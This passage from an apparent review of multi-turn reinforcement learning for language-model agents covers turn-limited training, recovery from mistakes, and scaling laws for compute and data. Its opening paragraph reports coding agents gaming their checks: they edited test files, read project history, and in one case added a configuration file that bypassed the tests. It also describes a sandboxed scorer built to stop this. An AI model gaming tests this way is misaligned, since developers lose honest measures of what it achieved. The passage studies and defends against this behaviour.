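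Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found that agents read the project's history in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases and edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. Yan and colleagues saw an agent add a configuration file that bypassed the tests. In training, each of these shortcuts would earn a reward and become more common. Yan and colleagues now use a scoring program that copies only the agent's changes into a separate sandbox, leaves out such configuration files and restores the official tests.

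The harness can cause a subtler error by repairing the model's mistakes. If it corrects a badly written tool call and the episode succeeds, the reward reinforces the bad call. Liu and colleagues tested this by training on 160 tasks that the model could already solve at least sometimes. A public training recipe that allowed such repairs reached about 70% success and then collapsed by the eleventh pass through the tasks. Ending an episode with no reward after an invalid call delayed the collapse until about the 42nd pass.

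Also checking the model's raw text, before the harness cleaned it up, prevented the collapse, but success stayed around 80%. Success rose to 95.8% after the team also fixed the uneven loads and the mismatch between the generating and training programs. The same system fixes did not prevent the collapse in versions without the raw-text check. A developer who fixed only one of these layers could easily have concluded that the problem lay elsewhere.

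With the curated tasks and these fixes, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified. To save machine time, the team stopped training on any task the model solved in all eight attempts and counted it as solved from then on. When they retested a sample of these retired tasks, the success rate had fallen from about 95% at update 350 to 85% at update 500. The training score barely reflected this decline. A 9-billion-parameter model trained the same way stayed at 97%, so the smaller model may have lacked the capacity to keep old skills while learning new ones. Retesting a few retired tasks during training would reveal the loss and take little machine time.

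## What multi-turn training improves and how the gains grow with scale

A higher benchmark score shows that training helped, but not what the model learned. A shop's support agent that settles more complaints may be making better choices at every turn, or it may make as many mistakes as before but fix them better. The difference matters because some mistakes, such as refunding the wrong order, are hard to undo. Developers also want to know how quickly the gains grow as they spend more on training, but much of the evidence for this comes from single-turn problems.

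### More attempts or more turns

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure called Pass@(K,T). It is the probability that at least one of K independent attempts at a task succeeds when each attempt can take at most T turns. To estimate it, they run n attempts with the same turn limit, count the successes, s, and calculate

1 − C(n − s, K) / C(n, K)

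where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. If the support agent settles a complaint in 2 of 10 attempts, the estimate is 20% for one attempt and 67% for four.

Raising K, the number of attempts, shows whether a model can solve a task at all, while raising T, the number of turns, shows whether it benefits from more interaction. More attempts cannot always replace more turns. For example, an agent that must ask for an order number before it can look up the order cannot do both in one turn, however many times it tries.

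Earlier studies of single-turn mathematics found that an untrained model often catches up with a trained one if both get enough attempts, which suggests that training mostly makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Zhai and colleagues got a different result with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that need two linked searches. After reinforcement learning on 200 questions, the model scored 33.5% with one attempt, slightly below the untrained model's 36.3%. With 64 attempts, it solved 81 of 100 questions, while the untrained model solved 77.

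After reinforcement learning, the model solved five questions it had previously missed and missed one it had previously solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a fifth of the time. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. A copy trained to imitate solutions to the same 200 questions solved only 73. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that this copy missed, and missed one that the copy solved.

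Single-turn results also vary. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that training on mathematics often reduced the share of problems a model could solve in 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a puzzle the untrained model rarely solved, that share rose from 34% to 51%.

Zhu and colleagues applied the measure to four multi-turn benchmarks, using 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. In a version of Frozen Lake without slippery ice, the agent has up to 70 turns to cross a map. In DeepCoder-MT, it has 10 turns to write a program and revise it after seeing test results. BFCL allows 24 turns of software function calls, and InterCode-SQL allows 10 turns of database queries. With the full number of turns, the trained models outperformed the untrained ones at up to 128 attempts.

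The advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded with the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Untrained, quarter of turns | GRPO, quarter of turns | Untrained, all turns | GRPO, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
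| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

Some of the gaps at a quarter of the turns are too small to mean much. But the untrained version of the 8-billion-parameter model beat the trained one on all four benchmarks, including by 11 points on DeepCoder-MT. Some Frozen Lake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but Zhu and colleagues calculated how many remained possible, and both models scored far below that limit.

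### Better at recovering than at choosing

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained 4-billion-parameter models in identical situations, half from each model's episodes. They sampled 16 next actions from each model and compared their average quality. On Frozen Lake, they calculated exactly how good each move was, assuming perfect play afterwards. On DeepCoder-MT, they measured quality as the share of tests that the next program passed.

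The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8% of situations on Frozen Lake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT, but in 65.7% and 67.3% of situations where the previous action had been a mistake. It was also more likely to complete the task from those situations (51.3% versus 38.6% on Frozen Lake, and 38.5% versus 22.9% on DeepCoder-MT). Its advantage generally appeared late in an episode, and it often did worse early on.

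The researchers created these mistakes artificially, using random moves on Frozen Lake and a smaller model's damaging edits on DeepCoder-MT, so they may differ from the mistakes agents make themselves. But in a BFCL test on 191 histories where one of the models had actually made a faulty tool call, the trained model corrected the fault 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model.

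The DeepCoder-MT measure may also be unfair to the trained model. Submitting a program that fails most tests can still reveal what is wrong with it, so doing so may be a sensible first step when nine turns remain. This objection applies less to Frozen Lake, where the calculation already accounts for future turns.

This pattern is unsurprising with an outcome reward, because an agent that gets everything right at once receives the same 1 as an agent that makes four mistakes and repairs them within the limit. During GRPO training on DeepCoder-MT, the model's reward for whole episodes rose by 0.331, but the average quality of its single steps fell by 0.097. The support agent could similarly learn to act on its first guess and fix mistakes later, which would be a bad way to handle actions such as refunds.

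Zhu and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the actions, mainly on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Most of the trained model's individual actions were plausible under the untrained model, but the untrained model gave the complete successful episodes far lower probabilities than the trained model did. Small changes at many turns can therefore add up to a large change in what the agent achieves. These probabilities are weaker evidence than the comparison of actions, because a model on average gives its own output a higher probability than another model does.

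### Training with different turn limits

If the outcome reward does not account for individual steps, a developer could reward the steps directly. On Frozen Lake, using the exact value of each move as a process reward largely removed the weakness at low turn limits. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, also helped there.

Most realistic tasks have neither exact values nor many repeated states. On BFCL, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO when turns were scarce. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each action from 0 to 10, but even this strong judge's ratings were not consistently useful as rewards.

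Their alternative, BudgetMix, keeps the reward the same and varies the turn limit. For each group of attempts, the program picks a limit at random between 10% and 100% of the maximum, in steps of 10%. On Frozen Lake, the limits are multiples of seven up to 70. The prompt includes the limit and the number of turns left, and an attempt that runs out of turns scores zero. The agent has to choose well early on when the limit is short, because it has little room for repairs, but it can still practise recovering when the limit is long.

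The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model on DeepCoder-MT.

| Share of turns allowed | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.8% | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 59.8% |
| 75% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| 100% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, both model sizes and three training methods, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half, 4.0 with three-quarters and 1.3 with all of them. With all the turns, it was behind in 2 of 24 comparisons, by less than half a point each time. The average turn limit during training is 55% of the maximum, so training episodes should also take less compute.

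Some of the benefit may come from learning to ration turns. The ordinary models had trained only with the full limit and were then given a prompt stating a much smaller one. But BudgetMix also stopped the quality of single steps from declining during training, so rationing probably doesn't explain all of the benefit.

Zhang and colleagues' Elastic Horizon looks for one suitable turn limit at each stage of training, whereas BudgetMix avoids settling on one. A developer who knows how many turns the finished agent will have might reasonably prefer Elastic Horizon. BudgetMix looks safer for an agent that has to work under many different limits.

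### Harder tasks, larger models and demonstrations

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) tested how the gains from multi-turn training depend on the task and the starting model. Their main environment was TextWorld, a text adventure game with adjustable difficulty. Training with PPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 17% to 88% on games with two rooms, three objects and a four-step solution. The final score was lower, at 68%, with four times as many rooms, and 54% with four times as many objects. With more of both, training raised the score from 3% to 51%.

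Keeping track of objects was evidently harder than navigating. A larger model also scored higher, though it gained less from training. On games with four rooms, six objects and an eight-step solution, the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 1% to 59% and a 7-billion-parameter model from 28% to 72%.

Training on simpler games carried over to harder ones. A model trained on games with many rooms but few objects solved 51% of games with many of both, the same share as a model trained on those harder games. In ALFWorld's household tasks, a model trained on four other kinds of chore scored 82% at picking things up and putting them down, while a model trained only on that chore, with the same amount of data, scored 63%.

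The number of turns allowed in training also mattered. On the simplest games, PPO reached 55% with 6 turns, 73% with 8 and 88% with 16. The 15-point gain from 8 to 16 turns is substantial, although the paper describes the benefit as levelling off after eight, which is twice the length of the best solution. On SWE-Gym, a set of real programming tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3% when it could make 10 tool calls and 22% when it could make 40. The 40-call setting also allowed twice as much text, so the extra calls may not explain the whole difference.

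Wang and Ammanabrolu then divided a fixed budget between demonstrations and reinforcement learning, assuming that one demonstration costs as much as ten episodes. They trained the model on the simplest games and tested it on both those and the eight-step ones.

| Demonstrations | Episodes of reinforcement learning | Simplest games | Eight-step games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
| 20 | 800 | 62% | 15% |
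| 40 | 600 | 72% | 44% |
| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |

They recommend 60 demonstrations and 400 episodes, but the table doesn't support such a precise choice, since the score on eight-step games drops from 59% to 35% and then returns to 55% across neighbouring rows. Demonstrations alone scored 10 points higher than the recommended mixture on the simplest games and only 4 points lower on the others.

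The table does support starting with some demonstrations. Even with 5,000 episodes, reinforcement learning alone reached 88% on the simplest games but only 12% on the eight-step ones. But the demonstrations need to come from a similar environment. Models that first imitated ALFWorld solutions collapsed when they later trained in TextWorld, and vice versa.

The type of reward made a large difference on SWE-Gym. GRPO barely improved the model, to 4.2%, when the reward required every test to pass. Rewarding the share of tests passed raised it to 22%, while using tests written by GPT-4.1 raised it to only 9.3%. The evaluation had only 25 tasks and measured the share of tests passed, which favours the model trained on that reward. But the result fits the earlier finding that partial credit helps when complete successes are rare.

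### Predicting the return on more compute

None of these experiments shows what would happen with ten times as much training. For pre-training, developers use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small runs that predict the results of larger ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed one for reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

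R(C) is the success rate after compute C, R_0 is the starting rate, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the rise is. The success rate follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so researchers call the relationship a log-sigmoid law.

A simpler alternative is the log-linear law:

R(C) = R_0 + b log(C / C_ref)

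Here C_ref is the compute at which the success rate is R_0, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. Suppose a model's success rate starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway from its start to that ceiling after 10,000 hours on one GPU, with B = 1. The table compares the model's log-sigmoid curve with a log-linear one that has the same slope at that halfway point.

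| GPU-hours | Log-sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

The predictions are practically the same after one doubling but differ by more than 26 points after two tenfold increases. A developer therefore can't tell from a short run which law applies, even though that determines whether a much larger run is worth paying for.

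Khatri and colleagues' experiments used over 400,000 GPU-hours. In the largest, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Different training methods had different ceilings, so a method that looked better in a short run could do worse in a long one. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Calculating the model's last layer more precisely reduces the mismatch between the program that generates answers and the one that trains the model. With their starting method, this change raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once they had combined it with their other improvements.

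To test both laws, Cheng and colleagues fitted them to the first 200 updates of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, then continued training to update 350, nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 updates very well. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the log-sigmoid law predicts. Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics than for coding and planning.

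They also propose an explanation for why both laws work. In their mathematical model, training shifts probability towards strategies that lead to correct answers, and either law approximates this shift over a limited range. The proof covers training on a single prompt after the language model has stopped improving at carrying out each strategy.

All of these runs trained models on single-turn reasoning, and Khatri and colleagues leave multi-turn training to future work. In multi-turn tasks, longer episodes, unreliable environments and sudden collapses could all make the curve less smooth. Zhang and colleagues cite an encouraging result from Hilton and colleagues (2023), who found that a longer horizon changed the coefficient of a scaling law for reinforcement learning but not its exponent. If that held for language-model agents, longer tasks would need more training by some fixed factor,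 but returns would not diminish any faster.

### Dividing a budget for agent data

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, studied multi-turn tool use directly. They asked whether a developer should pay for more environments, more tasks or more attempts at the same tasks. An environment here means the tools, rules and checking program that the agent works with, while a task is a particular request. They measured loss as L = −log p, where p is the success rate on new tasks, and varied one kind of data at a time to fit

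L = K D^(−α) + L_∞

where D is the amount of that kind of data and L_∞ is the loss that more of it cannot remove. The table gives the exponents for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and code, and the share of the removable loss that a doubling would eliminate.

| What the developer doubles | α | Removable loss eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
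| Attempts at each task | 0.11 | 7% |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, training method and type of task. More attempts mostly reduce noise in situations the agent has already explored, while a new environment can require different behaviour. Adding tasks brought almost no improvement when there were few environments.

By this definition, the same code repository with a different tool interface counts as a new environment. Where the researchers could separate the effect of new repositories, apps or websites from that of variations within them, the new ones brought most of the benefit, with an exponent of 0.44 compared with 0.28 for the variations. In one comparison on software repairs, replacing 64 variants of one repository with eight variants each of eight repositories raised success on unfamiliar repositories from 18.0% to 26.1%.

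The best choice can depend on price. Outside mathematics and code, synthetic tasks and synthetic environment variants had similar exponents, but a variant cost about 23 times as much, so tasks were the better purchase. New repositories or apps were the best value up to roughly $40 each, but a repository or app with working tests may well cost more.

He and colleagues combined the exponents with the compute each factor uses to calculate how to divide a larger compute budget. With ten times the compute, a developer would use about 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many attempts at each task and a model 1.8 times as large. They fitted this rule to smaller runs and tested it on a 14-billion-parameter model. It predicted a success rate of 51.7%, and the model reached 51.3%. Putting nearly all of the budget into repeated attempts, which He and colleagues call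 the dominant practice in open-source agent training, gave 42.9%. A more balanced split, based on scaling laws for pre-training, gave 47.3%.

That test used about 8 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, over 100,000 times fewer than the roughly 10²⁵ needed to pre-train a leading model. Its tasks were mathematics and code, and nearly all of the variety came from changes to a single Python tool. The finding that variety helps more than repetition is well supported at this scale, and Wang and Ammanabrolu's ALFWorld results also support it. The exact proportions may not apply to a much larger model.

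Developers may also need to vary the harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers who add tasks and environments often keep the same harness, and it studies harness variety as a separate way to help agents generalise.

### Training more or running longer

A developer can also improve results by increasing inference compute, the compute a finished model uses each time it works on a task. In the November 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference compute.

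The estimate comes from OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, on the AIME mathematics competition. When OpenAI increased inference compute 100-fold, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so the same gain would take about twice as many tenfold increases. A later chart, which included o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. If we take these readings literally, going from 20% to 80% would take a 4,000-fold to 8,000-fold increase, so the estimate of 10,000 is rounded.

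Ord argues that reinforcement learning was nevertheless a bargain at first because developers had spent so little on it. Raising its cost tenfold, from 1% to 10% of the cost of pre-training, increases the total by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase in spending on reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach would have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

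*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from the research group Epoch AI, accepts that reinforcement learning often helps by making longer outputs useful, but cautions against relying on the 10,000-fold figure. The estimate relies on slopes read from a few points on charts with missing labels, and better training methods can change those slopes. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, for example, their improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

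Epoch AI also expects the high cost of inference to be temporary. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at about a third of the cost.

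Epoch AI's objection to the exact figure seems right. The scaling laws for reinforcement learning have held when tested at two to four times the compute used to fit them, but those tests give little evidence about a factor of 10,000. Ord's more general point, that returns were diminishing and further gains would become expensive, doesn't depend on that figure, though better algorithms and environments could delay the problem considerably.

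Most of the evidence for this argument also comes from single-turn mathematics. Ord also compares o3 with GPT-5 on software repairs, where o3 needed about three times as many tokens to do equally well. But OpenAI had not published how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 received, and the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

In multi-turn work, extra inference includes extra turns as well as longer reasoning. Zhu and colleagues' results partly fit Ord's view, since ordinary training helped most when the agent had many turns. But BudgetMix reduced the number of turns needed. On DeepCoder-MT, the 8-billion-parameter model trained with BudgetMix did about as well with half of the turns as the ordinary GRPO model did with three-quarters. How much inference a trained agent needs therefore depends partly on whether its training encouraged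 it to finish early.
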